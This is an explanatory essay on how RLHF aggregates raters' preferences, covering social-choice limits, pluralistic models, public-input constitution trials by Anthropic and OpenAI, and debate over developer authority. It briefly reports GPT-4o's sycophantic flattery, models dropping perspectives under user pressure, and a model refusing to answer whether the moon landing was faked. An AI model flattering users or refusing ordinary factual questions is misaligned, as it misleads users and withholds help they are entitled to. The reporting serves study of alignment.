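Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot so that people would not, on average, prefer any other permitted chatbot's answers to its own. Given the three raters' cyclic preferences, the chatbot would give each answer a third of the time.

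The exponential result for RLHF depends on an unusual mismatch. Raters mostly compare other answers with one that the starting model almost never writes, so the reward model learns little about the answers the chatbot can choose between. Developers often collect comparisons of their own model's answers instead, and Gölz and colleagues left open the case of a perfect match. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, so opinion on how RLHF usually performs may be improving. All these figures also assume that one person's satisfaction can be added to another's, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

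### Who counts

Drawing a random sample requires choosing a population first. Users are the obvious choice because a chatbot serves them directly, but it can also affect people who don't use it, such as a tenant whose landlord uses it to write to them. Sampling the citizens of one country suits a system that their government runs, but it leaves out most users of an international product.

Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system affects as the group to represent. This seems the fairest choice, but no register of these people exists, and the system may affect some of them far more than others. The researchers add that others would have to speak for small children and animals. Others would also have to speak for people not yet born, who may live with laws, science and habits that today's AI systems helped to form. No sampling method can show whether those who speak for these groups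 have understood them correctly.

Somebody must decide who may vote before a vote can be held, so a vote can't settle who counts. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. At present each developer decides who counts, often just by choosing a vendor.

A perfect sample would also capture only people's present preferences, not the better-informed ones that Yudkowsky wanted an AI to follow. A random sample of the world in 1800 would have contained few supporters of votes for women. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a minimum set of objectives that no preference can override, and accepts that this rules out many preferences people have. Someone must still write those objectives. González Barman and colleagues suggest using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a moral boundary for raters' guidelines, because many countries have already accepted it,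 at least formally.

People also disagree about what makes a pool representative. Some think its membership should match the population's proportions, while others think it should include every important perspective, however rare. In a pool of 40, a group that makes up 1% of the population would get 0.4 seats under the first standard and a whole seat, two and a half times its share, under the second.

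González Barman and colleagues make a good case for inclusion. Drawing on feminist philosophy of science, they argue that people on the margins of a society can notice mistaken assumptions that everyone else takes for granted. One such person may be enough to point out that an answer about housing assumes the reader has a bank account. But raters can't explain an objection by clicking on the answer they prefer, and if the other 39 raters choose differently, training will almost eliminate the effect of that one vote. Including rare perspectives therefore does little in ordinary RLHF unless the developer gives them extra weight or lets raters discuss the answers.

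Giving some groups' ratings extra weight conflicts with the democratic principle that it shouldn't matter who cast which vote. It also requires deciding which groups deserve it. Gender, ethnicity, age, class and nationality are the usual candidates, but a pool could be balanced on all five and contain hardly any religious people.

### Choosing a better rule

Despite the impossibility results, some rules are better than others. With an s of 5, Nash learning guarantees people at least 39% of the achievable satisfaction, while RLHF guarantees only 16%, even without a limit on drift. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a way to train simple reward models so that they violate unanimity and majority preferences less often than models trained with the Bradley–Terry method.

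A developer could also openly choose the rule for combining raters' preferences. Conitzer and colleagues propose asking several people to rank the same answers and combining their rankings with a named voting rule before training the reward model. Mishra wants developers to publish the rule they use. The developer would have to pay for several rankings per prompt instead of one and defend its choice of rule.

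How to combine different groups' preferences is partly a moral choice. Suppose answer X is worth 9, 9 and 1 to three groups of equal size, and answer Y is worth 6, 6 and 5. X has the higher average, 6.3 against 5.7, but Y is much better for the group that does worst. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that ranges from maximizing the average to maximizing the outcome for the worst-off group. One number sets where a system falls in that range, and a developer cannot derive the right number from a theorem.

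### Giving more than one answer

Arrow's theorem concerns a single ranking for everyone, which a chatbot doesn't always need. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to be "pluralistic".

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question together. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable. If asked about assisted dying, it would set out the main positions instead of choosing one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this. The user gives up brevity and a definite recommendation, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. If the limits are too wide, the model may present a fringe theory as equal to a well-supported one.

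The variety may also not last beyond the first reply. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that sycophancy can make a model drop other perspectives once a user pushes for agreement, and reports signs of this in two leading models.

A steerable model adopts the perspective that a user or developer asks for, such as a Catholic or a libertarian one. This suits people whose values differ from the model's usual ones. Steering can also reduce a varied group to a stereotype, as when Anthropic's model greatly exaggerated Russians' disapproval of sex outside marriage. The developer must still decide which perspectives to refuse.

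A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. This is useful for simulating a survey, but less so for giving advice. If 60% of people favour lending money to a brother and 40% oppose it, two users with identical problems could get opposite advice by chance, and neither would learn of the other answer. The model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

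Another option is to give different groups different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider two equally common types of user who prefer opposite answers. Each user gets a utility of 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other. Any single policy achieves an average of 0.5, while a model that knows each user's type can achieve 1.

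Their method learns from one comparison per person and gives every group, even when groups overlap, the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy.

The model needs each user's group as an input, both in training and when it answers. Grouping users by their taste in coffee may be harmless, but grouping them by religion or politics means collecting or guessing sensitive information. The developer must also define the groups in advance, and people who differ from the rest of their group can still be poorly served. Satisfying each group also doesn't settle what the model should do when an answer affects people outside the group, as a persuasive leaflet against a minority would.

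A reward model can also record disagreement and score disputed answers more cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They used Anthropic's 2022 data, which mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of these prompts. Using the low end of each estimated range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

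This gives a minority that strongly objects to an answer nearly a veto. The rule is sensible for weapon-making instructions, but it could also make a chatbot avoid accurate information about contraception because some raters disapprove of it.

Some decisions need a single answer. Conitzer and colleagues compare separate AI systems to a dinner party that splits up between two restaurants, and note that a national government cannot divide its citizens so easily. A single system that decides who qualifies for a benefit must apply one standard to people who disagree about what that standard should be.

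## Trials that asked the public to set the rules

Critics who doubt that any panel of raters can represent everyone sometimes propose consulting the public earlier, when the developer writes the rules. One rule can apply to many comparisons, and people can debate its wording before anyone trains a model on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried a version of this with about a thousand people.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

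In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that works on public input into technology, asked Americans to help "pick rules" for a chatbot (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Because the trial built on Constitutional AI, the public's list of principles, or constitution, could be used in training without new raters.

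A survey company matched the 1,002 participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) to the adult population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this screen had produced poor data. They assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, although the poll they cite found that only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023.

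Participants voted on statements on a website called Polis, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, and participants added more than a thousand. The researchers then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that a change of principles could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

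Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

(share of the first group that agrees) × (share of the second group that agrees)

If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a statement, about 76% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.38. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, so every principle needed support from at least 72% of each group.

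*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone else too. The scoring rule answers part of this objection, since the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one. But the groups came from voting patterns, so disabled participants, for example, had no veto unless they happened to vote as a large bloc. The rule also keeps out anything on which the two groups seriously disagree, which is where it matters most who decides.

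The researchers chose the cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction to the judge model, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues admit that each of these steps could make the result less faithful to what the public wanted.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad behaviour to avoid.

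Participants mostly agreed with each other. On the median statement, the gap between "agree" and "disagree" votes was 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public input could overcome partisan divides, but people easily agree on generalities. Two people who both want a respectful chatbot may disagree about whether it should correct a user's religious belief. The participants saw no examples of a model's behaviour and could not discuss the statements with one another. They also did not say which principle should take priority when two conflict, and the researchers left that to the model.

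### How the two models differed

The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the human comparisons used to train both models to be helpful. This is similar to keeping the same raters and changing their guidelines, except that an AI judge applied each constitution.

The two models were about equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, and the other model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. People hired through Surge AI compared the models in conversation and found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the models were 22 points apart on a chess-style rating, so raters would favour the higher-scoring one about 53% of the time. The paper's text treats a higher score as better, but its table labels the row "harmfulness", so it is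 unclear which model raters found less harmful.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The test uses questions that the text gives too little information to answer, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man in a phone shop, followed by a question about which one was confused. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, such as age and religion, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues connect that larger improvement to the principles on accessibility. The principles on impartiality may also have helped, because a model that avoids taking sides will more often reply that it can't tell.

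The public's model had almost the same political profile as the company's. On OpinionQA, the opinion-poll test that Santurkar and colleagues devised, both models were relatively close to the same political groups, which ranged from very conservative to very liberal. The public's model matched every group 2 to 3 points less well, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Replacing a San Francisco company's rules with those of a cross-section of Americans therefore did not make the model's politics more like those of Americans.

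The public's model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the examples do not show how often an ordinary user would notice a difference. They also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), which evaluates constitutions of this kind, noted that nobody had investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle.

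The new rules produced a modestly different model, as the guidelines claim predicts. But this was a weak test, because half of the ideas were the same as in the old rules and the new ones were seldom radical.

### OpenAI's grants

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democracy chose the winning teams, whose members came from 12 countries.

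The teams tested ways of consulting people, and several found agreement on difficult subjects. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced policies with American participants on subjects including vaccine information. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), every policy had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. Each session also included a few people, always outvoted, who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason.

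Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a lasting public mandate. This fits the evidence that people form some of their preferences while answering. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people and more enthusiastic about how models behave. Most teams had serious trouble recruiting people with poor internet access. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organization, held discussions in person as well as online, but speech recognition software transcribed Tagalog and other local languages poorly.

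The Collective Intelligence Project also ran an assembly for OpenAI in 2023. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that about 1,000 people ranked the risks of AI and showed concern about overreliance and misuse. They did not write rules for a model. OpenAI left it to a new "Collective Alignment" team to feed public input into its models.

### Checking the Model Spec against public opinion

That team's main study, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. The sample covered far more countries than Anthropic's American one, but about a third of the participants lived in the United States and all had to read English. The other countries had fewer than 40 participants each on average. Even if OpenAI had picked them at random, a result for one such country would have a margin of error of about 16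 percentage points.

The participants ranked four answers to each of several invented prompts, explained their rankings, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. They did not write rules or read the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts, mostly on matters where the right behaviour is debatable.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, one of its own models, and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

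The 80% figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 Thinking on human preference data, and it acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model applied the Spec. The model's rankings might therefore have matched people's fairly often even without the Spec. Having the model rank the answers again without it would show how much of the agreement came from the Spec.

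OpenAI then looked for changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, an AI model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed all proposals internally against its safety policy and product plans. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

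One change OpenAI adopted concerns political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old text allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new text allows content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, party or politician. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them, so the change mostly clarified the existing rule.

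OpenAI turned down two other popular ideas, at least for now. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its existing intentions but needed more research and safeguards first.

OpenAI's argument about political targeting is good. A person who judges a single tailored leaflet cannot see what ten million of them might do to an election. But OpenAI could have presented this argument to the participants and asked them the question again. It lists the lack of time to deliberate and weigh trade-offs as a limitation of the study.

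In January 2026, OpenAI published the participants' criteria in a form others can inspect. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, then made a shorter version that keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. To test the criteria, they asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, to rank new answers. A little over 60% of the time, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria.

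The shorter version can leave out points on which participants disagreed. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to avoid moral or religious commentary, while others wanted it to include the Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither request, but it requires a comment on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants. They released the criteria as a tool for measuring models and stress that the views are not OpenAI's.

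### Advice without a vote

None of these participants could bind the developer. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's constitution but remained free to ignore that constitution in its products. OpenAI decided which proposals to accept, and said in advance that it would be less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major developers have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

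Critics suspect that such trials make a company's rules look democratic while leaving its power intact. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) makes this case against Anthropic, which published a 79-page constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and other contributors as authors, and also thanks external reviewers. Abiri points out that the document never mentions the 2023 trial and argues that it incorporates none of the trial's lessons, even though Anthropic had shown that public input was feasible and gave different results.

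Abiri overstates the contrast by treating 50% overlap as 50% divergence. A principle that appears in only one constitution does not necessarily conflict with the other. The trial had also influenced a product by then. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research.

That addition is the best evidence for the defenders' reply that advice can change decisions even when nobody has to follow it. Publishing the rules may help too. Carlsmith (2026), one of the constitution's lead authors, speaking personally, argues in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that a public document lets people see what a company intends, give feedback and hold the company to account. Abiri answers that transparency differs from authorization, since readers who object to a rule cannot remove it.

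The record so far supports a limited version of the reply. Public advice has added a principle and clarified a rule, and neither change appears to have burdened the company much. When participants wanted something OpenAI considered dangerous, they did not get it. A developer may be right to refuse in such a case, but if it always makes the final decision, it does not meet the critics' demand for shared control. Huang and colleagues recognized a related danger, that their method could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run.

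A government could try to make public input binding, but Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of an AI constitution would face First Amendment obstacles in the United States. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly that is independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would consider how fast AI should advance, not how a chatbot should answer.

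*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) addresses the models' values directly, with a proposal for countries that build their own models. Citizens would keep revising the constitution and mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreements, which Anthropic's consensus score filtered out, stay on record. In a computer simulation, the process held up when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the smaller deliberating body acted in good faith. The simulation did not cover whether a company would agree to train on the result.

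## Whether the words "human feedback" hide the developer's authority

Participants in the public trials could advise OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies made the final decisions. Some critics argue that the term "human feedback" obscures this kind of authority by suggesting that people in general decide how a chatbot behaves. In practice, the developer picks the raters, writes their guidelines and overrules ratings it considers mistaken. Anyone who takes the term at face value will credit or blame "humans" for a company's choices.

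"Human feedback" began as a technical description. In the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, it was the alternative to a reward that programmers had written as a formula, and nobody claimed that the person watching the clips represented anyone else. The charge that the phrase hides the developer's authority became serious when developers began using the same method to shape products for the public and described the result as alignment with "human values".

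### Three versions of the charge

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) criticises the word "alignment" for hiding the developer's authority. It takes the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for a word that unites people because nobody fixes its meaning. Almost anyone can support aligning AI with human values until somebody has to say which humans and which values. Developers have to make that choice when they collect ratings, but the word "alignment" doesn't show who made it. In one study the paper cites, researchers asked raters how far an edited answer improved "alignment with human values" and left them to work out what that meant.

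Detailed definitions at least make the developer's power visible. Google, for example, stated that it took its definition of safety for LaMDA, an early chatbot, from its own AI Principles. When raters define the terms instead, a few American crowdworkers may decide for everyone, even though the process looks more democratic. Kirk and colleagues warn that this kind of dominance could be "even more dangerous when disguised". Their warning fits Anthropic's 2022 assistant better than InstructGPT, because Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves.

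Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, call Anthropic's approach "hands-off". They contrast it with a warning from the Anthropic researchers who had proposed helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as goals a year earlier. Those researchers wrote that whoever deploys an AI must "take responsibility for the way that alignment is defined".

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also doubt that vague instructions make raters independent. A worker who needs the next job has a reason to guess what the employer wants, so even raters from many countries may lean toward the values they expect a Western company to hold. If so, a developer could influence ratings without writing anything down. The argument is plausible, but Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues rely on earlier research about data workers and did not test it on people who rate chatbots.

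The result has been called "ethical opacity". The criteria are vague, the public seldom learns who the raters were, and companies keep changing their models. A user who objects to a chatbot's moral judgment therefore can't find out whose judgment it was.

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* makes a commercial version of the charge, arguing that when people talk about AI that does what we want, "we" means private companies with products to sell. It calls much alignment work "product development in disguise" and compares RLHF to a focus group. The comparison is apt because people in a focus group give real opinions, but the company invites them, writes the questions and decides what to sell. Still, a company that trains its model to please customers gives them some influence, even though neither they nor the raters represent humanity as a whole.

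None of these critics tested what people understand by "human feedback". If most users already assume that OpenAI decides how ChatGPT behaves, the phrase hides little from them. The evidence that developers control the process is much stronger, at least at OpenAI, which chose raters partly because they agreed with its researchers. When users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI blamed itself rather than shifting the blame to them.

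### Why a developer should listen to a rater

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto makes the charge more precise by asking why a developer should follow a rater's judgment.

If raters stand in for a developer that lacks the time to judge every answer itself, the developer has no reason to keep a rating it disagrees with.

If raters provide evidence, they may know something the developer doesn't, so it would be irrational to discard a rater's judgment just because it is surprising. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community's opinions, such as whether most people find a joke offensive.

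If raters have authority, they have a right to share in the decision because of whom they represent. The developer then has a reason to follow their verdict even if it still thinks they are wrong. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have such a right. A group might have it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to accept their decisions.

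Coyne argues that raters could have authority over a developer that pays and instructs them, because the developer could stay out of their decisions, as governments do with the independent agencies they create. This is possible in principle, but a law usually protects an agency, while a developer could dissolve an inconvenient panel unless a contract or statute prevented it.

Each role requires a different way of collecting ratings:

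| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the developer's own labels, or with each other | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Compare raters with each other | A single verdict is usually enough |
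| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or good judges of its opinions | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to say this?" | Don't expect agreement | Whatever rule is fair, perhaps a majority vote |

Suppose 100 raters consider whether a chatbot may quote an offensive word from a popular song, and 60 say yes. If their job is to apply the developer's judgment, the developer's policy already contains the right answer, and the raters who got it wrong, whether 40 or 60, need more training. If their answers are evidence of public opinion, the 60–40 split is the useful finding. If they have the authority to decide, the chatbot may quote the word, even if the developer would rather it didn't.

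### Why selecting for agreement rules out representation

A developer that selects raters who agree with it cannot also claim that they represent the public, because it has removed the people most likely to overrule it. Selection can remove these people even if the developer only wants to exclude careless applicants.

A screening test might have 20 questions, four of which depend on contested values. Two equally careful applicants would each match the developer on 90% of the questions where their values don't differ from the developer's. The applicant who shares the developer's values scores about 90% overall. The other disagrees on all four contested questions and scores about 72%, below the 75% cutoff that OpenAI used as a rough guide for InstructGPT. The developer may mistake that low score for poor work.

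Training raters with model answers has the same effect as correcting them when they differ. Coyne therefore considers any mixture of extension and authority inconsistent. Evidence and authority can go together. For example, people respect a jury's verdict both because it is likely to be right and because the jurors are ordinary citizens chosen at random.

Raters can both carry out the developer's wishes and provide evidence of what the community thinks in one special case, when the developer sincerely wants its chatbot to follow the community's idea of what is offensive. The raters should then report the community's view, and the developer should choose them for knowing that view rather than for sharing the researchers' taste. If the developer screened them for agreement with its researchers instead, its good intentions would not make the pool any more representative.

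### Misattribution

Coyne identifies three ways developers confuse these roles, including "self-defeat", where one part of the process undermines another. For example, OpenAI treated applicants as sources of knowledge by asking which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, but it also screened them for agreement with its own labels. Anthropic wanted its workers' independent judgment but discussed hard cases with them on Slack.

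"Fragmentation" happens when instructions don't specify the raters' role. InstructGPT's evaluators had to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater could take "harmless" to mean what OpenAI would allow, another what the public would accept, and a third what actually causes no harm. Coyne suspects this explains some of the low agreement between raters, which is plausible but untested.

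The critics' charge is closest to "misattribution", which occurs when a developer's public account of its raters doesn't match how it used them. A company might announce that experts or representatives of the public had shaped its chatbot, even though it overruled them whenever they disagreed with it. If the chatbot then caused harm, the raters would seem to share the blame, while the company had kept nearly all the control. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from other philosophers' work on technology.

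On this account, calling the ratings "human feedback" is not in itself misattribution, because feedback that extends a developer's judgment is also human feedback. A company misattributes the ratings when it adds a claim that its process doesn't support, such as that they express society's values.

Coyne sorts some well-known papers by the role they gave raters:

| Role | Papers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
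| Extension | OpenAI's 2019 style and summarization experiments, its 2020 summarization project and InstructGPT | Researchers supplied the standard and checked raters against it |
| Evidence | Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Workers used their own understanding of the goals |
| Evidence | DeepMind's Sparrow | Raters reported whether an answer broke a particular rule |
| Authority | "Jury learning" (2022) | The system's user decides which groups' judgments count, and in what proportion |
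| Authority | Group robust preference optimization (2024) | Training gives priority to the groups that the model serves worst |

Some of these classifications are debatable. DeepMind wrote Sparrow's rules, so the raters who applied them were arguably extending the company's policy. In jury learning, whoever runs the system chooses the jury and could pick one that will give the verdict they want, so the jurors don't clearly have the independence that Coyne says authority requires. None of the chatbot projects in the table gave raters authority.

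### Three replies

The first reply is that OpenAI hid nothing. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and Kirk and colleagues praise them for explaining how researchers, raters and the company had shaped the model. The researchers also named raters and customers as influences, so they weren't claiming sole authority. This is a good defence of the paper but a weaker one of the industry, because few people who use a chatbot read the discussion section of a technical paper, and developers have since published less about their raters.

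Another reply is that the developer should keep authority so that someone remains accountable. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer about a medicine and the raters were only extending the company's judgment, the company is clearly responsible. If a panel of independent doctors had approved the answer, or representatives of the public had voted for it, the company could share the blame with them. Coyne thinks it may be better to leave responsibility with the developer than to risk a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for the harm.

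This is a strong argument against giving raters authority carelessly, but it also makes misleading language harder to excuse, because people can hold a company to account only if they know it made the decision. Holding the company to account after a harm also doesn't give anyone a say beforehand.

Defenders can also say that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Coyne mentions property rights, reputation and perhaps a right to free speech. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as part of one of its three goals. Coyne gives the company's interest considerable weight for style and helpfulness, but only a little for other subjects, and weighs it against the risk of elitism and paternalism when a few designers decide matters that affect everyone.

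The right role for raters may therefore depend on the subject. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for each quality, with its own raters and instructions, instead of asking one pool which answer is better overall. Someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne answers that this decision also requires choosing among extension, evidence and authority, but the developer will make that choice until somebody else has the power to make it.

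### Choosing a tone

The charge should be weakest for matters like tone, since hardly anyone would feel deceived to learn that a company had chosen how its chatbot sounds. No fact settles whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and Coyne sees no moral need for a company to consult the public about it. Raters may know more than the designers about what customers enjoy, so the company might use their judgments as evidence, but raters have no right to insist on their preferences.

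A chatbot's manner can have moral effects. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that phrases like "I'm sorry" can lead people to think the system has feelings, and so trust it too much or treat it as a confidant. GPT-4o's flattery was also partly a matter of tone. A company's property rights don't settle whether it may use a tone that misleads or harms its users.

The Model Spec treats tone as a weak default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that users can change such a default without asking, just by the way they write. In October, OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules and said that style should adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Each user therefore has more say over tone than before, and raters and guideline writers presumably have less.

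Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that OpenAI removed or played down passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity under the heading of style guidance, and argues that loving humanity is not a stylistic preference. The developer decides what counts as style and what counts as a value, so even a policy of letting users choose the style depends on the developer's judgment.

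### Taking a political stance

Coyne's example of a political case is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne assigns this case to authority and thinks developers should seek binding input from the community, because the decision affects everyone and people reasonably disagree about it.

The example supports that conclusion poorly. Joe Biden won the election, and a rater who knows this can supply evidence. Coyne recognizes this fact but treats whether to state it or refuse to answer as a separate, political question. If a representative panel voted for refusal, though, a user who wanted to know the result would be denied a true answer because other people found it unwelcome. A majority's right to govern doesn't obviously include a right to make a reference tool withhold facts.

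Abortion is a better example. Doctors can supply facts about the procedure, but no fact settles how to weigh a woman's choice against the moral status of a fetus. A company that trains its chatbot to take one side could influence a great many conversations, and its reputation and property rights seem to be weak grounds for doing so. The argument for giving representatives of the public a real vote is much stronger here, although someone would still have to decide which country's public to ask.

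Developers generally respond by trying not to take sides. OpenAI makes its default of objectivity harder to override than its default tone, so a user who wants a partisan answer has to ask for one explicitly. Newsroom America reports that the October revision kept this rule and barred the model from guessing which perspective a user would like to hear. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude similarly should not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, but should also avoid false balance where the evidence is clear.

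Neutrality limits the company's influence but doesn't remove it. The company still has to decide which questions are contested and which have a clear answer, and an activist on either side of the abortion debate may think it has drawn that line in the wrong place. If raters it had screened for agreement then rewarded the answers it considered balanced, describing the result as what "humans" consider balanced would be seriously misleading. Describing the raters' preferences about tone as what "humans" prefer would be a harmless simplification.

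### Rulebooks that state the company's authority

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish their main rules and state who has final authority. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority. "Root" rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation. "System" rules, the second level, also come only from OpenAI. Instructions from developers who build products on the model rank third, users' instructions rank fourth, and weak defaults called guidelines rank last. OpenAI says it keeps root rules to a minimum and leaves the remaining decisions to the lower levels.

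According to the March explanation, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI also concedes that deciding what is "helpful and safe" is "inherently value-laden" and that a more intelligent model would not remove the need for those decisions. The InstructGPT paper said something close to this in 2022, but the March explanation is intended for the public.

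OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The first is "faithfulness to human intent", and the others concern limiting harm, being honest, supporting people's own choices and acting with care. The order of authority did not fundamentally change, and Mowshowitz notes that the Spec is still the only source of root-level instructions.

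Like "human feedback", "human intent" could mislead readers, who might take it to mean the intentions of humanity, or at least of the user. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that it covers the intentions of users, developers and OpenAI, and that OpenAI's limits come first when these conflict. The Model Spec also includes the principle that "humanity should be in control" of how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped, but humanity has no place in the order of authority except through the company, its customers and its users. OpenAI discloses this order in the same document, but general terms such as "human intent" and "humanity" sound more democratic than the order itself.

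Anthropic's constitution similarly gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when the people and organizations Claude works for disagree about safety. Anthropic writes that this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom. This is almost purely the accountability reply. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. A document about character probably leaves more to the model's judgment, which makes it harder to tell exactly what the company has decided.

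### What publication does and does not answer

Publishing the rules for a model's behaviour answers much of the complaint about concealment. Users who dislike an answer can check whether the developer intended it, critics can quote the rule they oppose, and the company will find it hard to blame raters for a rule it published. OpenAI has also released a set of test scenarios for comparing its models' behaviour with its Model Spec.

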